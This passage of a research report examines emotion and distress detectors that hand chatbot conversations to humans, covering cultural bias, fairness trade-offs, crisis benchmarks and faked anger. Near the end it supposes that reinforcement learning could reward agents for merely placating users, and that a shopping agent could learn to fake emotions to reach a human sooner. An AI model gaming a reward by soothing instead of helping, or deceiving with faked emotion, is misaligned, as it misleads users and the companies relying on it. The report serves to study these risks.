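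The rules for showing emotion depend on the audience as well as the culture. Someone may joke roughly with friends, write formally to a bank and tell nobody about depression. Rai and colleagues cite reports that depressed people hold back negative emotions when their community stigmatizes mental illness. Norms also affect whether anger gets results, so some customers have a reason to exaggerate it.

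Distress can also take forms that aren't on a list of emotions. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes *kufungisisa*, a Shona expression from Zimbabwe that means "thinking too much" and covers anxiety, depression and physical complaints. In Latin American communities, *nervios* ("nerves") can include headaches, stomach trouble and poor sleep as well as worry. A user who tells a chatbot in English that they have been "thinking too much" and can't sleep may be describing serious distress, which a literal reading could mistake for the effects of a busy week.

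Models seem generally biased toward obvious emotions. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark of emotional responses that differ between cultures, found that models predicted striking emotions such as surprise and amusement too often, and subtle ones such as contentment and embarrassment too rarely. This bias would presumably harm customers from cultures that value restraint the most, although the benchmark didn't test escalation.

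### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to let members of a community label its messages. The tweet audit suggests that this produces different and more consistent labels. For anger, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 among AAVE speakers and 0.50 among the other annotators. The detectors' anger labels also matched those of the other annotators more closely than those of AAVE speakers, so a company that used the other annotators' labels to evaluate the detectors would underestimate the problem.

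Community labels are therefore very useful for testing a detector, but the evidence that they can fix one is weaker. Dorn and colleagues gave the language models worked examples with explanations by AAVE speakers, and overall accuracy hardly changed. They also tested Latimer, a version of GPT that its developers had trained further on community histories and other diverse texts. Latimer's false positive rate for anger was 2.6 times as high on AAVE-heavy tweets, slightly better than GPT-4o-mini's ratio of 2.8.

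Speech models became much more accurate on a language when they were trained on recordings in it. When Geng and colleagues trained the Chinese speech model on German recordings, its accuracy on German rose from 62.8% to 98.5%. Training the German model on Chinese recordings raised its accuracy on Chinese from 52.2% to 84.2%. But training on data from the group being assessed did not help with depression. The predictions of the model that Rai and colleagues trained only on Black participants' posts had a correlation of 0.126 with those participants' depression scores, compared with 0.132 for the model trained on white participants' posts.

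More data probably helps only when it contains a usable signal. More examples helped with the German actor because the anger was audible to anyone who knew what to listen for, but more public posts won't reveal depression if people leave it out of them. *CO-VADA* takes another approach for voices, converting training recordings so that the same emotion occurs in other speakers' voices and the detector can't rely on who is speaking.

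A simpler option is to keep the detector and change the threshold for each language. Suppose a shop escalates when there is at least a 20% chance that a customer needs a human. If that chance corresponds to a score of 0.6 in English but 0.4 in Japanese, because its Japanese-speaking customers complain more mildly, the shop can use those scores as its thresholds. Calibration by group extends this to the whole scale by converting every score into the probability it corresponds to in that group.

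This needs a lot of labelled chats. To estimate a 20% probability to within about 5 percentage points, workers would have to check roughly 250 chats with similar scores in each language. For a crisis that affects one conversation in a thousand, 250 chats would probably contain no cases. A new threshold also can't improve a detector's ability to tell chats apart. Raising SpanEmo's threshold for AAVE until the false positive rate fell from 60% to 25% would make it miss more people who were angry.

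Software can easily identify a customer's language but has more trouble with dialect, and guessing dialect comes close to guessing race. Many customers would reasonably resent that, and EU privacy law treats data about race as especially sensitive. Dialect density is useful for auditing a large collection of messages, but it is a poor basis for giving individual customers different thresholds.

Personal baselines avoid this problem by comparing each user's messages with that user's earlier ones. If a customer puts "-ass" in every message, it stops counting as a sign of anger, and if a very polite customer drops "please", the change stands out. Saito and colleagues tested a simple version that used only the user's previous message, and it helped only in English. They didn't compare dialects. A baseline also can't help with a first message, and it would treat misery as normal for someone who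 has been miserable from the start.

### Why a trigger can't be equally fair in every way

Even a company with good data for every group has to decide what equal treatment means. It might want alerts to be equally reliable for all groups, which requires equal precision. It might also want customers in every group to face the same risk of a miss or a false alarm, which requires equal recall and equal false positive rates. When base rates differ between groups, it generally can't achieve all three.

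The reason is arithmetic. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

false positive rate = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

If a detector has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it raises no false alarms or detects no true cases.

Suppose 10% of Spanish chats and 5% of English chats need a human, perhaps because the shop's Spanish help pages are bad. With a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both languages, 1,000 Spanish chats produce 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones, for a precision of 40%. The same number of English chats produces 30 correct alerts and 95 false ones, for a precision of 24%. To raise English precision to 40% without losing recall, the shop would have to cut the false English alerts to 45. The false positive rate would then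 be 4.7% for English speakers and still 10% for Spanish speakers.

The AAVE audit probably contains a real example of precision giving a misleading picture. The published rates imply that the labels marked anger in nearly half of the AAVE-heavy tweets and in about one in eight of the others. Some of that difference may come from the labelling, since the AAVE speakers marked almost every emotion more often across all the tweets. If SpanEmo's recall was the same for both dialects, about 57% of its anger flags were correct on AAVE-heavy tweets and about 33% on the rest. A vendor that published only precision could claim that the detector worked better for AAVE, even though it wrongly flagged calm AAVE writers more than twice as often as other calm writers.

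Which measure to equalise depends on what an alert does. If it offers a customer a human, a false alarm does little harm, and a shop can reasonably use the same probability threshold for everyone and accept some difference in error rates. If it sends a message to someone's mother, a false alarm does real harm, and the false positive rate matters more. For suicide risk, the worst outcome is that members of one group are much less likely to get help, so recall should come first. Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to look for the people the detector missed.

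## Distress that is not plainly expressed: test conversations, clinical studies and cases

Some of the people a detector misses give it very little to detect. Others tell the software exactly how they feel, but no human ever finds out. Four situations get confused here, and a detector's chances differ in each:

| Situation | What the software has to work with | Could a detector catch it? |
|---|---|---|
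| The user tells the chatbot but hides it from people | A plain statement | Usually. The hard part is getting the information to someone who can help. |
| The user implies distress without stating it | Hints, often spread over many messages | Sometimes, at the price of more false alarms |
| The user gives flat or very short replies | Almost nothing, unless earlier messages were livelier | Rarely from text alone |
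| The user stops writing | Silence | Not from words, though a missed check-in would show it |

A reply of "fine" could mean anything, like the one-word answers on the eye clinic's calls. Comparing it with the user's earlier messages helps only if those were different. Silence is even more ambiguous. Some users leave because a reply dissatisfied them, as many of Saito and colleagues' users did, but many others close a chat because they have their answer, so if every silence triggered an alert, almost all of the alerts would be wrong.

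### Told to a chatbot and to nobody else

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she had used the word "depression", but they did not know she was suicidal. Neither did her best friend or her human therapist. The friend later found nearly 1,800 pages of the ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop.

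ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, so detection doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. It is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted the line, and nothing in the conversation would have connected her to a human unless she took the next step. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess suicide risk. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature launched 15 months after Rottenberg's death, and it could have helped only if she had named someone in advance.

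This case shows that a person can talk about suicide to a chatbot for months while the people closest to them, including a professional, don't know. A company therefore can't assume that somebody in the user's life already knows. The case can't show how common this is, or whether an alert would have saved her. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. That may be true, but without ChatGPT she might have told nobody.

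The known cases are also a skewed sample because of how they become public. Rottenberg's log survived, a friend thought to look for it, and her mother is a journalist. People who confide in a chatbot and then get help rarely make the news. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a UK poll of people who had used chatbots for their mental health. A fifth said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis, and 9% said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Both figures are the users' own judgments, and nobody knows how they would have fared without a chatbot.

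### How many users show signs of crisis

In autumn 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. It also estimated that about 0.07% show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency.

Totals based on that 0.15% have grown with ChatGPT's audience, so the increase is not evidence that users have become more suicidal. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 figure of over 1.2 million people a week, and NPR calculated 1.35 million in August 2026. The 1.5 million mentioned earlier is based on the audience of a billion given in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

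The true rate could be higher or lower than 0.15%. The estimate covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint, answer flatly or have stopped writing. But when a condition is this rare, even a low false-positive rate can inflate the estimate a lot. If the method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%. The weekly figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

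### What patients leave out and clinicians miss

Clinicians miss a great deal even though they can ask follow-up questions and see the patient's face. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with UK family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they wanted to discuss. Patients often left out their social circumstances and their worries about possible diagnoses.

They also cite a UK inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, even though many had known risk factors such as earlier self-harm.

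The 88% figure is based on the staff's judgment, not on what patients said, so it doesn't show that these people had denied being suicidal. Some may have denied it, others may have answered honestly and become suicidal later, and others may not have been asked. Each explanation has a different remedy. Better detection of hints might help with concealment, but it would not help someone whose crisis began a month after the appointment.

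The ratings may still have had some value despite the 88% figure. Suppose staff rate 9,500 patients as low-risk and 500 as high-risk, and nine low-risk patients and one high-risk patient die. The high-risk patients are about twice as likely to die (0.2% against 0.09%), but nine in ten deaths are in the low-risk group because it is so much larger. A chatbot's detector would have the same problem if it sorted a billion users into a small flagged group and an enormous unflagged one.

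People may be more open about distress with software than with clinicians. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people spoke to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who thought a person was involved. This fits Rottenberg's case. It also creates a dilemma for using emotional signals to trigger human oversight, since some users may be open with a chatbot because they think no human will find out.

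### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A trigger can fail by not noticing distress, or by noticing it and doing too little. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 had a single message, and nearly all the others had three.

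Each conversation had a checklist of things a good reply should do, averaging about ten items, such as recognising the specific kind of distress or giving the right crisis line. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many of their own. The researchers ran 25 models on every conversation three times, and a panel of three separate language model runs graded the final replies. The panel agreed with clinicians (kappa 0.73) somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64).

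The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the items, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Muse Spark also wrote by far the longest replies and dropped to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. Models were very good at avoiding harmful content and moralising. They were much weaker at giving users practical steps to reduce their distress, where the median was 46%.

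The best-known result is that in 35.3% of the conversations where models had recognised the crisis, the final reply missed at least one of the resource items on the checklist. A model that suggested a general helpline could fail because the clinician wanted a specific service. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026, in TIME) therefore overstates this result when it describes the research as showing that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

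Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these conversations, using a language model for the first pass. In 94.5% of them, the model had encouraged the user to contact a human at some point, such as a crisis line, a professional or a friend. In 18%, the final reply contained no such suggestion, sometimes because the model had made it earlier and then dropped it. Only 5.5% had none at all. Combining this sample with the published counts gives a rough picture of 100 conversations:

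| What the model did | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one item on recognising the crisis | 32 |
| Recognised the crisis and met every resource item | 44 |
| Recognised the crisis and suggested human help, but missed a resource item | 23 |
| Recognised the crisis and never suggested human help | 1 |

Incomplete recognition was therefore far more common than recognising a crisis without referring the user to anyone. But the 32 probably overstates how often models failed to detect distress. Clinicians agreed on only 75% of their judgments about recognition, apparently because some wanted the reply to name the distress while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it.

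Models seldom left something out because they were unable to include it. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own failed replies next to a reply that met the item it had missed. The models could nearly always pick out the reply that met the item when they knew which item to look for, but mostly preferred their own when they didn't. In 39.4% of their explanations about resources, they argued that the omission was right. The experiment can't show why a model wrote the original reply, but it suggests that developers could close much of the gap by changing what they train models to regard as a good answer.

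A perfect DistressBench score would not mean that a model had escalated the conversation to a human. Under the test in *SCOPE*, giving users a phone number to call doesn't count as connecting them with a human. All of these models left it to the user to contact someone, as ChatGPT did with Rottenberg.

### Hints without a plain statement

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,308 test texts that suggest suicidal thoughts without stating them. They kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it contained such thoughts. According to Peart and colleagues' summary, DeepSeek-R1, one of the eight models tested, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

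These figures don't measure false alarms, because every text was a true case. A model that treated all users as suicidal would have missed nobody. The models are also old by now. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, in which the hints depended on cultural knowledge, 8.3% of GPT-4o's replies mentioned the risk, compared with 41.7% of GPT-5's.

Peart and colleagues' own experiment tested what happens when hints come one at a time. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine versions of an everyday conversation in which the user asks for help with things like dinner and a message to a friend. Each version contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well" for depression. The user mentioned either all five in the 21st message or one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided what kind of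 reply each version called for, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested any support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

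The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out, but four of the six models gave much weaker replies. GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support, but almost never as firmly as the support workers wanted, so its score depends on whether the measure counts any suggestion of support or only one that is firm enough.

The experiment may exaggerate the gap because the researchers graded only the reply to the 21st message, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor at the 11th got no credit. The replies also can't show whether a model failed to connect the signs or connected them and carried on with the recipe. The researchers also didn't test users whose remarks were harmless. Peart and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned to catch scattered signs might interrupt people who had only had one late night.

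Older models were slow to detect distress even when it was there from the start. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) followed simulated conversations for ten turns. In one about suicidal thoughts, GPT-5-mini scored 8.6 out of 10 for crisis detection at the first message, while GPT-4o caught up only around the ninth or tenth, when the user had made the crisis completely explicit.

A practical request can hide distress as well. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In its August 2026 results, newer models responded far better than older ones when the crisis was obvious. Many of the remaining problems arose when the model treated the user's situation as a task, for example by helping to write a farewell note. An outcome-based trigger would not fire in these cases either, because the task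 succeeds.

Distress may also look like anger or recklessness. Peart and colleagues cite a US survey in which men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When the survey's researchers counted these symptoms alongside the standard ones, men met the criteria for depression about as often as women (33.3% and 30.6%).

### A detector with a measured false alarm rate

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) reports both false positives and false negatives for a detector that reads the whole conversation so far. A small, fast model checks each message for signs that the user may harm themselves or someone else. A second model then checks any flagged message to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot a safety protocol to follow.

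The researchers tested the detector on 400 simulated conversations, which psychologists labelled without knowing what it had decided. It caught 92% of the conversations that contained a risk and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. For individual messages, it caught only 57% of those that contained a risk and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. Timing explains part of the difference. Of the 264 risky conversations, the detector first flagged 55% at the same message as the psychologists, 2% earlier and 35% later, and it missed the remaining 8%. The psychologists also often disagreed with each other about the exact moment.

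With the protocol, the estimated chance that psychologists would judge a reply to a risky message appropriate rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. This supports the idea that noticing risk and acting on it are separate skills, and that a developer can improve the second without retraining the chatbot. The authors work for Sword Health, which built the system, and the patients and conversations were artificial.

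Two-thirds of the test conversations contained a risk, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If 100,000 people each had one conversation and 150 of them showed signs of suicidal intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate, a detector with these error rates would catch 138 of them and wrongly flag nearly 15,000 other people, a precision of 0.9%. The real number of false alarms would probably be much lower, because even the "safe" test conversations drew on posts about mental health, which few ordinary conversations resemble. But a false positive rate of 1% would still mean about seven false alarms for every person caught.

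### Ranking people by risk

When a crisis line has more callers than counsellors, software needs to estimate which callers would be most at risk if they had to wait. It doesn't need to find people who need help, because everyone in the queue has already asked for it. Ranking callers requires a detector that can distinguish degrees of danger, which is harder than separating danger from safety.

Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which many developers use to flag content about self-harm, on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to a past or imminent attempt. The tool scored an F1 of 0.86 at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones. Labeling every post high-risk would have scored about 0.79, because nearly two-thirds of the posts belonged to the higher levels.

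Across all four levels, the tool's average F1 was only 0.40, mainly because it put too many posts in the most severe one. That makes it harder to tell who needs help first. Language models reached 0.56 when their instructions included the psychiatrist's definitions of each level. The same psychiatrist wrote those instructions and labelled the posts, so the models may have matched one expert's view more than the actual danger. The study didn't track what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so it can't show that answering them in order of predicted severity would save lives.

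Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in up to 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. This happened in 34% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated but in under 1% of those about planning a suicide, so the filter seemed to respond to agitation rather than suicide risk. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using Anthropic's own app may never encounter it. A crisis line that ranked callers by how agitated they sounded would similarly leave a calm person with a suicide plan waiting longest.

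Any ranking based on what people say also puts those who play down their distress near the back of the queue. A limit on how long anyone can wait would partly protect them.

### Asking people instead of watching them

One response to missed distress is to monitor more widely, with lower thresholds and software that stores remarks from earlier chats. Another is to ask people directly. Peart and colleagues note that the body that accredits US healthcare organisations requires mental health services to screen patients aged 12 and over for suicidal thoughts with a validated set of questions. In interviews with women who had experienced domestic abuse, some said they had told someone only after that person noticed something was wrong and asked.

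A question from the chatbot takes only a few seconds, so under the threshold rule it can come much earlier than an alert. Suppose ten users in 10,000 are in danger but only hint at it, and a detector flags 300 conversations, including six of theirs. Reviewers would have to read 50 conversations for each person they found. If the chatbot first asked all 300 users directly whether they were thinking about suicide, perhaps four of the six would say yes, along with six others. Reviewers would then read ten conversations and find four people. They would miss the two who said no, and given the inquiry's 88%, a reassuring last conversation is weak evidence of safety.

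Scheduled human contact, such as a weekly call, doesn't need a distress detector. It could reach people who answer flatly, and it makes silence informative, because a missed call is more noticeable than an unopened app. It also gives people several chances to talk, which matters if their state changes between conversations. But it takes a lot of staff time and can only reach people who are already known to a service and have agreed to be contacted, which excludes a stranger who mentions suicide to a chatbot for the first time.

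None of these studies compares the approaches directly, so choosing between them requires judgment. The strongest case is for putting people in touch with a human when they have plainly said they are suicidal, since they are relatively easy to detect and a helpline number may not be enough. Direct questions are a sensible next step for users who only hint. Wider monitoring looks like the weakest option on its own. It would produce the most false alarms, store the most sensitive information and still miss anyone who writes nothing. Some users would also start hiding what they now disclose. Peart and colleagues suggest a mode that would avoid some of these problems by tracking signs of distress across conversations only for users who switch it on after learning what it stores.

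## Faked, hidden and managed emotion: experiments and reports

Most people in detector tests probably had little reason to disguise their feelings. A trigger in actual use can give users a reason, because sounding upset then has consequences. Customers who want a human may act angrier than they are, people who fear a report to their family may say less, and developers may train agents to keep users calm. All three change the detector's input without changing how many people need help.

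### When anger costs nothing to display

Economists distinguish costly signals from costless ones. A costly signal is informative when it costs more for people who lack the quality it signals. A five-year warranty costs a company more if its kettles keep breaking, so buyers can treat the warranty as evidence that the kettles are good. Any company can print "reliable" on the box, so buyers learn little from the word.

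A calm customer has reason to fake anger at a chat agent when the benefit of reaching a worker sooner outweighs the effort, embarrassment or risk of a cold reception. Angry customers face almost none of these drawbacks, since they only have to type what they feel. Anger therefore distinguishes them from calm customers only while the drawbacks of faking outweigh the benefit for most calm customers. Moving angry customers to the front of the queue increases that benefit, and the drawbacks are probably small when customers swear at software instead of a person.

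The shop's trigger flags 200 of 1,000 daily chats, 120 of them correctly, and misses 60 customers who need a person. Suppose that some of the 800 unflagged customers discover that swearing gets them a person, that those who need one are as likely to try it as those who don't, and that the detector flags everyone who swears. Each alert still costs £4 and each rescue is still worth £20.

| Share of the 800 who fake anger | Alerts | Correct alerts | Precision | Daily gain |
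|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 120 | 60% | £1,600 |
| 20% | 360 | 132 | 37% | £1,200 |
| 50% | 600 | 150 | 25% | £600 |
| 80% | 840 | 168 | 20% | £0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | −£400 |

If everyone fakes the emotion, the detector flags every chat and its precision equals the base rate. The shop would get the same result by transferring every chat without a detector. Recall rises from 67% to 100%, so a vendor that published only recall could present the drop in precision as an improvement.

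The trigger as a whole breaks even when 80% of its alerts are fake, but each faked outburst loses the shop £2.50 on average, even when fakes are rare. Only 60 of the 800 fakers need a person, so a faked outburst has a 7.5% chance of being a useful alert, far below the shop's 20% threshold. The extra alerts also lengthen the queue for customers who are in real trouble but don't swear.

### Swearing at Apple's phone system

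Vice describes a Reddit user who called Apple to order a laptop keyboard, tried every option in the automated menu and then swore at it. The system stopped mid-sentence and apologised, and about ten seconds later the caller was talking to a technician. Cult of Mac's *Saying F**k You Could Get You To The Head Of The AppleCare Line* repeats the story and adds a comment from someone who claimed to have worked in quality assurance for AppleCare, Apple's support service. By that account, swearing only gets a caller to a "call director", who apologises and sends them back to the right department.

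This is very weak evidence. Both articles rely on one caller's story and on a report in The Next Web that many phone systems detect words suggesting that a customer is about to leave. Nobody seems to have repeated the call politely for comparison. The caller had also run out of menu options, and a system that transfers anyone it can't understand would have transferred the call without detecting any anger.

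Swearing doesn't get users to a human in every system. Claude Code only counts it, and Intercom's Fin also escalates when a customer asks for a human, so swearing at Fin may gain nothing.

### How many people do it on purpose

Surveys show that people often get angry with customer service, but they don't measure how often people show anger deliberately. Hospitality Net's *Twenty-One Percent of Customers Admit to Cursing at Customer Service Agents* also reports that 34% admit to yelling at an agent, and that 79% have repeatedly shouted "Agent" or "Representative" at a phone menu. People who shout "Agent" may be annoyed, but they are also asking for a human. Eddy (2016), in *Consumers Dissatisfied With Interactive Voice Response*, describes a survey of 1,321 Americans who often bypassed automated systems to reach a person, but people can do that without showing anger, for example by pressing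 zero.

Experiments on negotiation come closer to measuring how often people fake emotion. In *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, Jang and Bottom had pairs of participants bargain over a software contract by instant message. They urged some of the buyers to send angry messages and offered them up to $2.50 extra if the seller then rated them as angry. Eleven of these 37 buyers earned no bonus, compared with 3 of the 28 whose bonus depended on staying neutral. Jang and Bottom read this as reluctance to fake anger, though some of the eleven may have tried and been unconvincing.

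In another study, 110 adults recalled a past negotiation and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had deliberately expressed anger to get what they wanted. The median rating was 1 (not at all). In a third study, 125 students chose between imaginary negotiations that differed in points won and in the messages exchanged. Their choices suggest that they considered sending an angry message as bad as losing about 27,000 points. The most they could win was 15,000, so for these students k was clearly larger than G.

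All of these people were dealing with another person, or imagining that they were. Insulting a chatbot doesn't hurt anyone's feelings or damage a relationship, so customers may be much more willing to fake anger with one. The negotiation results are best treated as a low estimate of that willingness.

### Whether anger pays once a human answers

When an angry customer gets past the software to a human worker, the worker may or may not reward the anger. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues had 157 business students in Israel and Singapore play bank employees answering a complaint about a commission. Both versions of the complaint were angry, but the stronger one added exclamation marks, "How dare you!" and a demand for immediate compensation.

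In Israel, the stronger anger won an average of $259 and the milder anger $132. In Singapore, the stronger anger won $76 and the milder anger $218.

The researchers attribute the reversal to power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power as normal, which is high in Singapore and low in Israel. Among 131 business students at a US university, those with low power distance also gave more compensation to angrier customers, while those with high power distance gave them less. The first group seemed to respond to a threat, such as harm to the company's reputation, and the second to rudeness. When Glikson and colleagues reduced the threat in a final study, people with low power distance gave more to the milder customer, like those with high power distance.

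The participants gave out imaginary money, and the amounts varied widely within each group. The experiment in Israel and Singapore also did not include a calm customer, so it can't show that angry customers get more money than polite ones. In an earlier negotiation study that the paper cites, mild and moderate anger won more concessions than strong anger or none. A customer who swears to get past a chatbot could therefore reach a worker sooner but get a smaller refund.

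Faking adds another risk, because people can often tell. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013) reports two experiments, one face to face and one by video. Negotiators who faked anger met tougher demands than those who showed no emotion, because the other side trusted them less. Genuine anger had the opposite effect. In the video experiment, an actor produced genuine anger by remembering something that had made him angry, according to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*.

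*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which faked anger brought little advantage, made both sides genuinely angry and left lasting distrust. In Jang and Bottom's contract experiment, buyers told to act angry got no better terms. Sellers who perceived more anger put less effort into the work afterwards, although the instruction alone had no clear effect on their effort.

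A detector doesn't offer the same protection against faked anger, because most detectors learn from outsiders' labels. If a customer fakes anger well enough to convince an annotator, the flag counts as correct. Faking anger may even make a voice model more likely to flag a customer, since most of the models Luo and colleagues tested were much better at recognising acted anger than mild frustration from the voice alone.

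### What anger does to a language model

Users might also hope that anger makes the agent itself try harder. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, covering subjects from school maths to medicine. Accuracy usually changed very little. On the maths problems, an angry opening lowered the scores of four models by about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently. Stronger wording, such as "extremely angry" instead of "angry", made little further difference on medical questions.

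These were single questions with a right answer, and the models had nothing to concede, but when models bargain, they can make concessions. In *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language models played buyers and sellers in 20 price negotiations over things like furniture and cars. Buyers told to stay angry or disgusted often got lower prices than buyers with no emotional instructions. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded to anger and disgust, DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers hardly reacted. Negative emotions also made the talks more likely to break down.

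The buyers then learned a strategy, which was a table of probabilities for moving from one emotion to another between messages, such as from anger to sadness. A program tested a set of strategies, kept those that saved the most money in the fewest rounds, and combined and randomly altered them to produce the next set. Average savings rose from 11% after one cycle to 42% after five, and nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. The buyers practised against the same sellers they later faced in the test, so the strategies may work less well against other sellers.

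Neither experiment included a handover to a human, so neither shows that faked emotion can trigger one. The first suggests that customers gain little by being angry at a model that is only answering questions. Any gain will come from a rule that rewards anger, such as one that moves angry customers up the queue. The second is more worrying, because software bears none of the discomfort that holds people back. A shopping assistant that contacts companies for thousands of customers could learn by trial and error which emotion gets a human fastest, without anyone telling it to lie. That is an inference, but k would be close to zero in such a system.

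### Users who say less

People can also hide anger instead of faking it. Jang and Bottom's 110 adults reported faking calm and relaxed feelings much more (an average of 3.7 out of 7) than anger (1.8), and feeling more anger than they had deliberately shown. Those who misrepresented their emotions in these negotiations mostly made themselves look calmer or happier. If customers do the same with a company they need something from, hidden frustration could be a bigger problem for a trigger than fake anger.

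Distress can be hard to detect because people can't put it into words, but also because they hide it for fear of who will find out. The most relevant behavioural evidence on this fear is the virtual interviewer experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, in which people were more open when they thought the interviewer was fully automated. The experiment didn't involve a crisis alert or the risk of a call to participants' parents, so it can't show how many chatbot users would hide their distress. A real alert gives people more to fear, and a teenager with a violent father, for example, has a strong reason to say nothing once parental alerts are on.

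Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this loss. Suppose 100 users in danger would tell a chatbot about it, and the detector catches 90 of them. The company then announces that staff may read such conversations, and 30 of the 100 decide to say nothing. If the detector catches 63 of the remaining 70, its measured recall is still 90%, even though it catches 27 fewer people. The 30 who say nothing also lose whatever help the chatbot would have given them, such as the number of a crisis line.

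The announcement may still be worth it if a human reviewer helps the 63 far more than a chatbot could have helped the 100. Keeping the review secret would avoid the loss only until somebody found out, as happened with Claude Code's word list. After that, users would have good reason to distrust whatever the company said about privacy, and more of them would probably go silent than if the company had been open from the start.

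### Agents trained to keep users happy

Developers can also change the signal through training. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 tasks for agents that use software tools, in ten areas including airlines, banking and telehealth. A language model plays the user and is instructed to express an emotion such as annoyance, dread or relief. The simulated user can end the conversation normally or quit unsatisfied, for example because the agent keeps asking needless questions. If the user quits before the task is complete, the agent scores −1, even if it would have succeeded a few messages later.

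The researchers used this rule to select training examples, discarding conversations in which the user had walked out, and trained small models on 1,958 successful ones. The largest of these models completed 54.7% of the test tasks on average, up from 37.6% before training. The trained models generally broke company policy less often than the originals, even though learning to ask less could have led them to skip necessary confirmations. Sympathetic replies did not reliably lead to success. Across the models, they came with more follow-up questions, and users with some emotions, such as fear, were mostly less likely to get their task done.

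This kind of training doesn't reward an agent for just soothing the user, because the agent also has to finish the task. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns directly from its scores, could reward soothing alone, though Singh and colleagues didn't try it. If an ordinary failure scored 0 and the user walking out scored −1, an agent that couldn't finish the task would score higher by keeping the user placated to the end.

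The other method bases the reward on the user's mood itself. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 role-play scenarios in which a simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model, including trust. Each scenario has a starting point and a realistic target for both scores. For example, a user might start at 80 for negative emotion and 10 for the relationship, with targets of 30 and 50. If the conversation ends at 55 and 30, the user has moved halfway to both targets, and the model scores +50 on a scale from −100 to +100.

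During training, the model also gets credit for each reply that lowers the negative emotion or improves the relationship:

credit = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship score / 100)

Before using the credit in training, the method subtracts the conversation's average from each reply's credit, so that the result shows only which replies did better or worse than the rest. With this feedback, the small model Qwen3-8B went from −22.4 to +22.4, compared with −4.9 when it learned from only the final score. The model trained with this feedback also scored +16.6 with a different simulator, so it hadn't just learned to score well with the first one.

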